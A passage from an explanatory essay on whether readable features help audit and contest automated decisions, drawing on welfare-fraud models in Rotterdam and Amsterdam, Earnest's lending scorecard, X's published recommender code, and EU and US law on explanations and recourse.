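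The journalists never received the results of past fraud investigations, so they could not tell whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. Some of their altered records may also have described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The city's own evaluation showed that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random, a serious problem that could be found without knowing the inputs.

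### A variable with a name

The student lender Earnest decided on applications to refinance student loans using a scorecard whose variables and weights were chosen by people. One variable was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a college default. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* (2025) alleges that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest stopped using it in September 2017. In July 2025 the company denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million and not to use the variable or a ranking of schools.

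Because the variable had a name, it was possible to write a ban that both sides could understand. A ban on one coordinate of an embedding would mean little, since the coordinates are arbitrary. But establishing discrimination still required comparing how the variable affected different groups. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest had never tested its models in this way, even though it could read its whole scorecard.

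The investigation also found faults outside the scorecard. Until 2018, staff could override the model's recommendations, and internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases. When employees rejected an application, they had to choose the reasons from a menu. At various times the menu omitted educational variables that the model used, so employees picked another reason. The investigators needed the company's records to discover these faults, because even a simple points table could not have revealed them.

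### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a system called Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city used an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model, with 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. According to the Dutch government's public algorithm register, the system would show which data had led to each flag.

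The readable list also let outsiders object to specific variables. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, a council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to exclude age, though the council still opposed the whole project.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) describes the tests. The city trained the model on past investigations and ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model depended on how the city defined fairness.

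| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests one against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted different groups to bear an equal burden of mistaken investigations. But the second measure is the first multiplied by the fourth (for Dutch applicants, 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%), so as long as the model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, the city could equalise the second only if the fourth remained unequal.

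People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. To correct this, the city reweighted the cases in the training data and retrained the model. It gave less weight to cases where applicants with non-Western nationalities had needed investigating and more weight to cases where they hadn't, and did the opposite for applicants with Western nationalities. Most of the gap disappeared, but the last measure in the table became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and so did the rate of wrongful flags between parents and other people.

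In 2023 the city ran a pilot with nearly 1,600 new applications. (The register gives the dates as April to July, and Lighthouse Reports as June to August.) The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first tests. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city cancelled the project in November 2023.

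Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 120 of the 800 men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 146 of them. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. The city had reason enough to stop using the model because it could not show that the model was fair, but a pilot of this size was weak evidence of a lasting bias against women.

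Comparing outcomes revealed these biases, and neither account describes anyone finding one by reading the model's curves. The comparison required applicants' family status, as well as their gender and nationality, which the model did not use. It could reveal a bias only if someone thought to check for it. The city had not examined results for parents, so it missed a bias against them that Lighthouse Reports found. Because the method does not require a readable model, it also exposed biases among the human caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city went back to relying on caseworkers after the cancellation.

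A readable model could still have helped to explain the gaps. In an additive model, before the final conversion to a probability, the average difference between two groups' scores splits exactly into one part per feature:

difference in average score = difference due to feature 1 + … + difference due to feature 15

If women scored 0.30 higher than men on average, for example, the number of addresses might account for 0.20, assets for 0.08 and everything else for 0.02. The city could then look into the number of addresses first, although it would still have to find out whether women's higher scores were justified.

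This calculation requires individual records, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing. Lighthouse Reports had to design tests for the city to run and then work with the totals. The city had the records, but neither account mentions such a breakdown or gives a clear cause for the reversal, even though the model was readable.

### How much these cases can settle

The table separates the two kinds of readability from what the investigators were able to see.

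| Case | What investigators could examine | Main fault | Did they need readable inputs? | Did they need a simple form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia project | All the data and models | Asthma seemed to lower the risk of death | Yes | Yes, to notice it without already suspecting it |
| Rotterdam | Code, model, input list and leaked training data, but no outcomes | Higher scores for women and people with poor Dutch | Yes, to change one characteristic at a time | No |
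| Earnest | Company records, policies and messages | A college's default rate allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants | Yes, to identify the variable, but not to measure a gap between groups | No |
| Amsterdam | Code, versions of the model and total outcomes by group | Wrongful flags fell unevenly on different groups | No | No |

An auditor who wants to know whether a system makes more mistakes for one group than another should therefore start with outcomes, as Coots and colleagues did with an online lender. Readable inputs become more important when outcomes are missing, as in Rotterdam, or misleading, as in the pneumonia data. In each case, someone also had to give the investigators access.

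Four cases are too few to compare readable and unreadable systems, and they are not a representative sample. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of public bodies that gave the journalists such deep access. Amsterdam complied with their request at once, and Lighthouse Reports thinks this was because the city had worked hard to make its model open and fair. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

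Named features also make faults easier to report, because readers can understand that a city gave people higher fraud scores for speaking poor Dutch. Faults in unreadable systems may therefore go unreported, so counting known scandals could make readable systems look worse than they are.

Researchers can get around this problem by planting faults and measuring how many an auditor finds. *How to train your model organism* (2026) did this with clinical language models that had hidden biases about race, gender or age. An AI agent tried to identify each bias, first by questioning the model and then with tools that examined its internal workings. Three such tools helped it find racial biases. But one of them, which alters the model's internal vectors to see how its answers change, lowered the agent's recovery score for age biases by 0.21. Access to an unreadable model's internals can therefore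 help or mislead an auditor, depending on the fault.

A fairer test of readable features would put the same faults in a scorecard and an embedding model and give auditors equal time and access for each. None of these studies did that. Outsiders have also had few chances to inspect an embedding system that a company uses, although the social network X gave them one by publishing code from its recommender.

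## What outsiders learned when a recommender's code was published

The music service Pandora built its original recommender on human labels. For its Music Genome Project, begun in 2000, trained analysts listened to songs and scored each on up to about 450 attributes, such as tempo or the sound of the voice. Pandora then played listeners songs with scores similar to those of songs they liked. A musician could listen to a track and dispute its score, but Pandora kept the full scores private, so outsiders had little to check.

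X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommender's code while replacing hand-made features with learned ones, as other large platforms have done to improve accuracy. Its releases from 2023 to 2026 allow a rough before-and-after comparison, although X also changed what it withheld.

### The names in the 2023 release

On March 31, 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its "For you" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from strangers. Within hours, readers found labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_democrat". Twitter said it used these only to track metrics.

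The readable names made people suspicious but did not show how the labels were used. "author_is_elon" could be used to promote Elon Musk's posts or only to count them. The social scientist Gregor Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, took the earlier code as direct evidence of a preference for Musk's posts. An auditor could test that reading by finding out which parts of the system use the label. Even a label used only for counting might influence the recommender, because engineers who watch the count could abandon any change that lowers it.

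Anyone who could read the code could see how much it favored paying accounts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two University of St. Gallen researchers who later audited X's code, found that the first release multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warned against concluding that paying users reached two to four times as many people. A higher score might lift a post from tenth place to first in one feed and leave it out of sight in another, so only Twitter could measure the effect on reach.

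People also misreported the published numbers. Bekavac and Mayer cite a document in which one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author reacted to it. NYU CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) both put a reply at 27 retweets. But NYU CSMaP also puts a like at half a retweet, so 27 likes would be worth only 13.5 retweets, and the figure of 27 retweets is probably a mistake.

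### Tracing a post backwards through the 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer audited the version that X published in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines of code. Reading it in full was impractical, so they started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They used X's own announcements to identify which components to look for. They set aside code the main pipeline never reaches, and recorded a dead end wherever running code depended on something missing from the release. They also sorted the components into four classes.

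| Class | What an auditor can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | What the component does and how strongly | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II: parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | A reduction for posts by accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III: interface only | That a decision is made, and which signals it produces | Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
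| IV: opaque | Only a name | An internal list of "evergreen" posts |

One of their examples is a reply written by a paying user and scored for someone who doesn't follow that user. The reply first has to pass the 48-hour rule, which anyone can read. A ranking model called Navi then predicts the probabilities of 15 actions, such as a like or a repost. Finally, the code multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and reduces the total twice:

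score = 0.75 × 0.75 × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅) = 0.5625 × base score

The first 0.75 applies because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and the second because the post is a reply. If X uses these values, the reply needs 1.78 times the base score (1 ÷ 0.5625) of an original post from a followed account to rank level with it. But X can override both values in a configuration that it did not publish. The code also sets all 30 ranking weights to 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero. A reader can therefore learn the form of the formula but not which behaviour raises a post's score.

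This version no longer applies the multipliers of 4 and 2. Instead, paid status is one of Navi's inputs, and it may raise or lower a score by an amount nobody outside X can determine. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off, much as the journalists in Rotterdam switched the gender input. Because paid status is still a named input, anyone who had the model could easily run this test.

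They found 13 dead ends, including both ranking models, the real values of the weights, the instructions given to Grok, and whatever process decides that a post is evergreen and deserves extra routes into people's feeds.

The release also contained old code that appeared to be in use. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to settings that no longer exist, all in files left over from 2023. Some belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who searched for that word could have reported that X was suppressing its rivals, although the main pipeline never reaches those filters. Bekavac and Mayer checked only the published code, so they cannot show what X runs.

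### Labels that a language model writes

Some of the most readable features in the 2025 code are the hardest to check, because the release doesn't define the terms they use. When X switches this part of the system on, Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, including "spam", "low quality" and a score for "slop". Four filters can then remove posts that Grok has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Someone whose post is marked as spam cannot tell which standard it failed.

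Like the outside risk estimate in Rudin's credit data, these labels are one model's output used as another's input, and nobody can check a "low quality" label without knowing what counts as low quality. Bekavac and Mayer add an example from Meta's AI agent Muse. Files that a third party posted online show that the agent's "safety blocklist" blocks the websites of the BBC, the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, among others, so the word "safety" would have misled an auditor about what the list contains.

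Twitter's 2023 release included training code for an abuse classifier with eight named categories, but not the trained model or its data. A researcher who obtained those could have run the classifier twice on the same post and got the same answer. Grok, which X uses to label posts, may label the same post differently the second time. X stores each label after producing it, so an auditor would need the stored labels as well as the model and its instructions.

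Grok also labels whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for tracking metrics, much as Twitter had said of the 2023 labels. This time Bekavac and Mayer could check part of the claim, and they found no filter, adjustment or model input in the release that used the label. But the system can count how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it shows each viewer and log the count with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default, and it is unknown whether X has turned it on or uses the counts elsewhere.

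### A feed without hand-made features

On January 20, 2026, X published a different repository for a rewritten system. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine it, so their 13 dead ends are not evidence about this code. X states in the repository's description that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A Grok-based transformer called Phoenix now learns people's interests from their past likes, replies and shares.

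Phoenix first finds promising posts by strangers. One network turns the user's history into a vector, another turns each post into a vector, and the system retrieves the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the user's. Matrix factorization also uses dot products, but here networks produce the vectors. The transformer then takes the history and each candidate post as input and predicts the probability of 15 actions, including blocking the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum of these probabilities gives the post's score, as in the 2025 code.

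The named quantities now come at the end of the calculation instead of the beginning. An auditor with X's logs could check whether the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, but not what the predictions are based on.

The system still uses several hand-written rules. It removes duplicates, old posts and posts containing words that the user has muted. It also lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. These rules are easy to read, but they explain little about why one eligible post ranks above another.

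The January release left out the trained model, its training data and the weights in the final sum, as PPC Land (2026) reported. X told users it had withheld those weights for security reasons. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher who simulates social networks, told Engadget that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

In May, X (2026) released a small version of Phoenix with two transformer layers and vectors of 256 numbers, so researchers could finally run the process from start to finish. This helps them learn how the parts fit together, but what they find in the small model, whether bias or no bias, might not hold for the live one.

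In the 2023 code, auditors could see the boost for paying accounts in a single line that set a multiplier. X's description of the May code lists no separate boost for these accounts, but the system still fetches each author's verification status, and a reader cannot tell whether Phoenix has learned to favour accounts that pay. To find out, an auditor would need to run probes and deletion tests on the live model.

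### The weights that X published in August

X published much more on August 13, 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the new release included the weights in use, the rules that limit a post's visibility, and the code that trains and runs Phoenix. It did not include the live model's learned parameters.

Many readers immediately misread the weights. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a report −234, so they concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day. The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect. The table gives an example with invented probabilities.

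| Action | Weight | Chance that this viewer does it | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | +0.0250 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | +0.0250 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | +0.0200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.004% | −0.0094 |
| Total | | | +0.0606 |

If the chance of a report were 0.04%, the report term would subtract 0.0936 and make the total negative. So the weights reveal something about X's priorities, but their effect depends on probabilities that only Phoenix can compute.

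The release also contained more hand-set rules than the January description might suggest. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the code with the help of AI, lists five adjustments after the weighted sum. One reduces the score of an author's second post in a feed to 62.5%, the third to 43.75% and the fourth to 34%, which matches the formula

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

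where n is the number of posts by that author already ranked higher. Another rule can lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place. X also raised the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. An outsider can question each of these choices without understanding the transformer.

At the same time, X began testing a tool that shows some users which labels might have limited their posts' visibility. According to Social Media Today, an X executive suggested that people give a language model the source code and their account data and ask it what had affected their posts. The model could match a label to the rule that uses it, but it could not determine the reason for the label, because the code doesn't contain that information.

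### Withheld settings and unreadable models

X's recommender became harder to audit after 2023 for two reasons that people often conflate. X withheld information it could have published, and it moved decisions into models that would be hard to interpret even if published.

Nine of the 13 dead ends in the 2025 code are missing settings, lists, definitions or ordinary code, such as the ranking weights and the rules for awarding grey and gold checkmarks. X could fill these gaps with documents that an engineer can read. The other four are the two ranking models, the Grok labeller and a service that groups users into 145,000 communities that nobody has described. Auditors could test these four if X published them, but would still have to work out what the models had learned.

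The August release supports this distinction, although it concerns different code. Publishing the weights showed which predicted actions X rewards without requiring any change to Phoenix, but it did not show why Phoenix predicts that a particular person will reply to a particular post. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget in February that such decisions were becoming opaque even to X's own engineers.

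The 2023 system was only partly readable even before this change. It had many hand-made features, but it also relied on machine-learning models, and Fortune (2023) noted that the release left those models undefined. Outsiders could audit Twitter's explicit rules more easily than their replacements, but they were already unable to audit its learned predictions.

Publishing code does not prove that X runs it, whether the model uses legible features or embeddings. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to publish all of X's code and invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matches the running system.

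### Experiments on the feed itself

Most auditors of recommenders have worked without seeing the system's source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, in which only one audit inspected source code directly, and it did not study a recommender. Auditors usually create artificial accounts, collect what the system shows to real people, or run experiments. In a randomised experiment on Twitter, published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that ranking by engagement amplified emotionally charged posts and hostility towards political opponents.

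In the summer of 2023, a few months after the first release of X's code, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid US users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. X did not cooperate with the study. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

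Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. The researchers used software to classify these posts.

| Posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Average number of likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

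Liberal posts remained more common than conservative ones, but the algorithm raised the conservative share more than the liberal share. It also cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Each estimate is imprecise (the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points), but a combined measure of all the policy and news questions gives stronger evidence of a shift. The experiment had no detectable effect on party allegiance.

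Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. The two groups of users had chosen different feeds before the study, so unmeasured differences between them may explain some of the asymmetry.

Nobody could have learned this from the code, even though the 2023 release contained labels for Democrats and Republicans, because the effect depended on what people posted, how others reacted and whom the participants then chose to follow. The experiment does not show why conservative posts gained. The algorithm may have favoured them because they attracted more engagement, or because of some other feature or weight. Anyone who wants to change the result needs to know which, and an auditor would have to look inside the system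 to find out.

Researchers can also test a different ranking without access to X's system. Gauthier and colleagues describe another independent study, which used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in people's feeds. This changed how participants felt about the opposing party. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a later Stanford-led study found that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest. These results apply whatever kind of model produces the feed, but each describes the version running at the time, so the 2023 experiment cannot show whether Phoenix has the same political effects.

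### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes duties on recommenders that would help with both kinds of audit. Bekavac and Mayer describe three of them. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. This requirement suits a system with a few explicit rules, such as the checkmark multipliers. But a platform that relies on a transformer could truthfully say that the main parameter is a person's past activity, which would tell the user very little.

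Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling. This gives users a choice and lets researchers compare the personalised feed with another, as Gauthier and colleagues did with the chronological feed.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data needed to assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. Bekavac and Mayer make specific requests for the data their analysis lacked, including the live ranking weights and a sample of posts with Grok's labels. Regulators can already demand an explanation of how a recommender works, but researchers' right to see source code is uncertain because the Act's provisions for them neither mention nor exclude it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for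 three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

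## Whether affected people can contest a decision

The Digital Services Act helps regulators and researchers examine a whole platform, but a rejected loan applicant wants to get one decision changed. The applicant has to learn the reason for the rejection, check the fact behind it, and dispute that fact if it is wrong. If the fact is right, they can still try to change their situation and apply again. Named features can help with each step, but often only if the lender shares what it knows.

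### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, or how to find out. Under Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and be the principal ones, so a lender cannot simply say that an applicant's score was too low. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation of the regulation, adds that the reasons must match the factors the lender actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal factor even if its link to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, as with the age of a car. But it need not say how the factor counted, so a notice can say "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

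The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders could not use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own model was no defence. In a note, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

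The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to NCLC. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* lists two related circulars withdrawn the same day, one on the sample forms for giving reasons and one on investigating disputes about credit reports. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons because the Act and Regulation B require them, with no exception for complex models, and the 2026 rule kept the notices. Applicants have lost the regulator's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, but a court could reach the same conclusion from the Act and the regulation.

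### Taking reasons from a scorecard

The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a points table. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each attribute with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, or for all applicants. The table shows both comparisons for the hypothetical applicant who scored 559, assuming a cut-off of 570. The averages are invented.

| Attribute | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
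|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 0 | −1 | none | +8 | 8 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | −14 | +2 | 16 | +4 | 18 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | +3 | +2 | none | +2 | none |
| Payments 90 or more days late | +6 | +4 | none | +4 | none |
| Mortgages and other property loans | +3 | +1 | none | +1 | none |

Two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully send the same person different reasons. Both would list the late payment first. But a lender that compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed would give income as the only other reason, while one that compares the applicant with all applicants would list credit use and then income.

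The notice can also be inaccurate even when the scorecard is readable. Earnest's employees sometimes had to pick a reason from a menu that omitted variables the model used. Under an appendix to Regulation B, which the withdrawn circular cited, ticking the closest reason on a form is not enough if the lender used a different factor.

### Taking reasons from a complex model

Boosted trees have no points table, so lenders usually calculate SHAP values instead. For a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, the calculation is simple:

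SHAP value = points for the feature − average points for that feature

This is the same subtraction as in the table, with the sign reversed. Using all applicants as the baseline reproduces one of the CFPB's accepted methods, and using people just above the cut-off reproduces the other. SHAP therefore extends what lenders already did with scorecards, but it becomes less reliable when features interact.

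The lender then groups the features under reason codes, the standard phrases used in notices. Suppose a boosted-tree model deducts 10 points for the share of credit limits in use, 7 for the number of late payments, 6 for how recent they were and 5 for how late the worst one was. Credit use is the largest single factor, but if the lender groups the three payment features under "payment history", they total 18 points and come first. That seems fairer here, since all three may describe the same episode. But the lender chooses the groups, and it could keep an awkward reason out of the top four by splitting it into several smaller ones.

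Grouping also works for an embedding, up to a point. In a linear model with weights w, an applicant's embedding x changes the score, compared with the average embedding m, by

w · (x − m)

Rotating the axes doesn't change this total. A lender could therefore truthfully say that an applicant's transaction history lowered their score by 31 points. But it could not usefully divide the 31 points among the coordinates, because the division would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. "Transaction history" alone would probably not count as a specific reason under Regulation B.

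To give more specific reasons, the lender could delete one kind of payment at a time from the applicant's transaction history, such as overdraft fees or gambling, and see which deletion raises the score most. Applicants would recognise these reasons. However, the edited histories may look unlike any in the training data, and the model may be responding to a pattern that no single deletion removes, such as wages arriving later each month. Alternatively, the lender could use Slope's method, in which a transformer forecasts named quantities that go into the credit model. A notice could then cite a low chance that the applicant's regular income will continue.

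Little has been published on how lenders that use transaction transformers word their reasons for credit decisions. Public accounts of systems such as Nubank's nuFormer focus on accuracy. Nubank's customers are mostly in Latin America, where Regulation B does not apply.

### Checking the fact and disputing it

The notice names a factor, such as "late payments", but not the record behind it, so the applicant's next step is to find out which payment the lender counted. A US lender that relied on a credit report must say so, and the applicant can then get a free copy of the report from the credit bureau. If the applicant disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Here, a bank statement showing that the payment arrived on time should resolve the dispute.

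Correcting the report does not reverse the lender's decision, so the applicant usually has to apply again. Because the scorecard is simple, the lender's staff can work out that the score without the late payment is 581, above the cut-off of 570, and that reapplying would be worthwhile. But the lender doesn't have to disclose the points, so the applicant may never know this.

Some named features are also hard to dispute. Rotterdam's fraud model used caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and no document could show what the correct comment would have been. But a bank customer can dispute a card payment even if a transformer processes it. Whether people can check a fact depends on what the system records about them, and raw transactions are often easier to check than a clearly labelled human judgement.

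The US Federal Trade Commission's 2012 report to Congress on credit report accuracy has some of the best figures on disputes. In the study, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About one in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and one in five had an error corrected after disputing it. Slightly more than one in ten saw their score change. People without expert help probably find fewer errors and win fewer disputes.

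Those figures concern errors in credit reports and don't show how many lending decisions changed. Named features plausibly help people get more wrong decisions reversed, but no published figures appear to compare how often people dispute decisions, and how often they win, when lenders use scorecards and when they use embeddings.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

European law gives people a right to an explanation that goes beyond a list of factors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk.

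Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. A Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false. It appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least the following:

- the personal data used for each factor
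- the formula that produced the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges of data that receive the same value.

This is essentially a scorecard filled in for one person. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether the information was accurate. An embedding system could supply its data and formula, but its coordinates do not correspond to factors such as age or address, so the rest of the expert's list would make little sense.

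The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

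A lender can remove a late payment from an applicant's record, recalculate the score, and report the difference with any model it can rerun, including boosted trees or a transformer. The ruling therefore does not require legible features or a simple form. A transformer does make it harder to tell applicants helpfully which data was used, because the answer may be their entire payment history. A lender using a scorecard has an easier task but must still write an explanation, because the points formula alone would not satisfy the Court.

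A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This can help detect false explanations like the one CK apparently received, because someone outside the company can compare the explanation with the system. This disclosure would be just as necessary with a simple model.

Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what the company had to tell CK. The Vienna court then had to apply that decision.

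### The new right in the AI Act

The GDPR rules in CK's case cover decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 ruling summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it decisively. A score that an official merely considers along with other evidence may fall outside these rules.

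Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect. People can ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that credit scoring counts as high-risk.

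The start date is confusing because lawmakers postponed part of the Act in July 2026. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied generally since August 2, 2026, and Article 86 was not postponed. But the rules that classify the annex's systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2, 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the right will have little practical reach before then. That is probably correct, although a rejected borrower might argue that the annex already lists credit scoring. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up national authorities.

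Article 86 also doesn't specify what a good explanation looks like, and according to a manual written for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025), it gives companies no detailed instructions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for credit scoring, and proposes "justifiable AI" instead. Applicants may care whether the lender was right to count a factor, but a list of SHAP values can show only that the factor counted.

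### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

If the late payment was genuine, there is nothing to dispute. The applicant then needs recourse, a change within their power that would reverse the decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, showed how to find the cheapest one for any model that adds up weighted features. Their method solves this problem:

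minimise cost(a), subject to w · (x + a) ≥ cut-off and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's features, w is the model's weights and a is a set of changes. A(x) contains only changes that this applicant could make, so it excludes becoming younger or erasing a genuine late payment. The cost can reflect, for example, how far the person would have to move in the population's ranking on a feature. Standard optimisation software finds the lowest-cost set of changes or proves that none exists.

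The applicant with 559 points needs 11 more to reach 570. Suppose these changes are possible, with invented points and costs:

| Change | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce credit use from 45% to below 30% | 8 | 2 |
| Reduce credit use from 45% to below 10% | 15 | 5 |
| Raise monthly income from 4,200 to 5,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Raise monthly income from 4,200 to 7,000 | 5 | 9 |

Reducing credit use to below 30% and raising income to 5,000 would gain exactly 11 points at a cost of 6. Reducing credit use to below 10% would be enough by itself, at a cost of 5, so the software would recommend that.

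The refusal notice might not have suggested reducing credit use. Its main reason was the late payment, which the applicant cannot change. If the lender had compared the applicant with people who narrowly passed, the notice would not have mentioned credit use at all. The CFPB's circular noted that knowing the reasons can help people correct mistakes and improve their credit. But the reasons that are best for finding mistakes can be of little help in improving credit.

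The same formula works for a linear model on embeddings, but the answer might be to increase coordinate 317 by 0.4, which nobody can do. The lender would instead have to search through possible future transactions, turn each resulting history into an embedding and score it. Named features make recourse easier to find mainly because the lender can specify which changes a person could make.

### When the advice misleads or no advice exists

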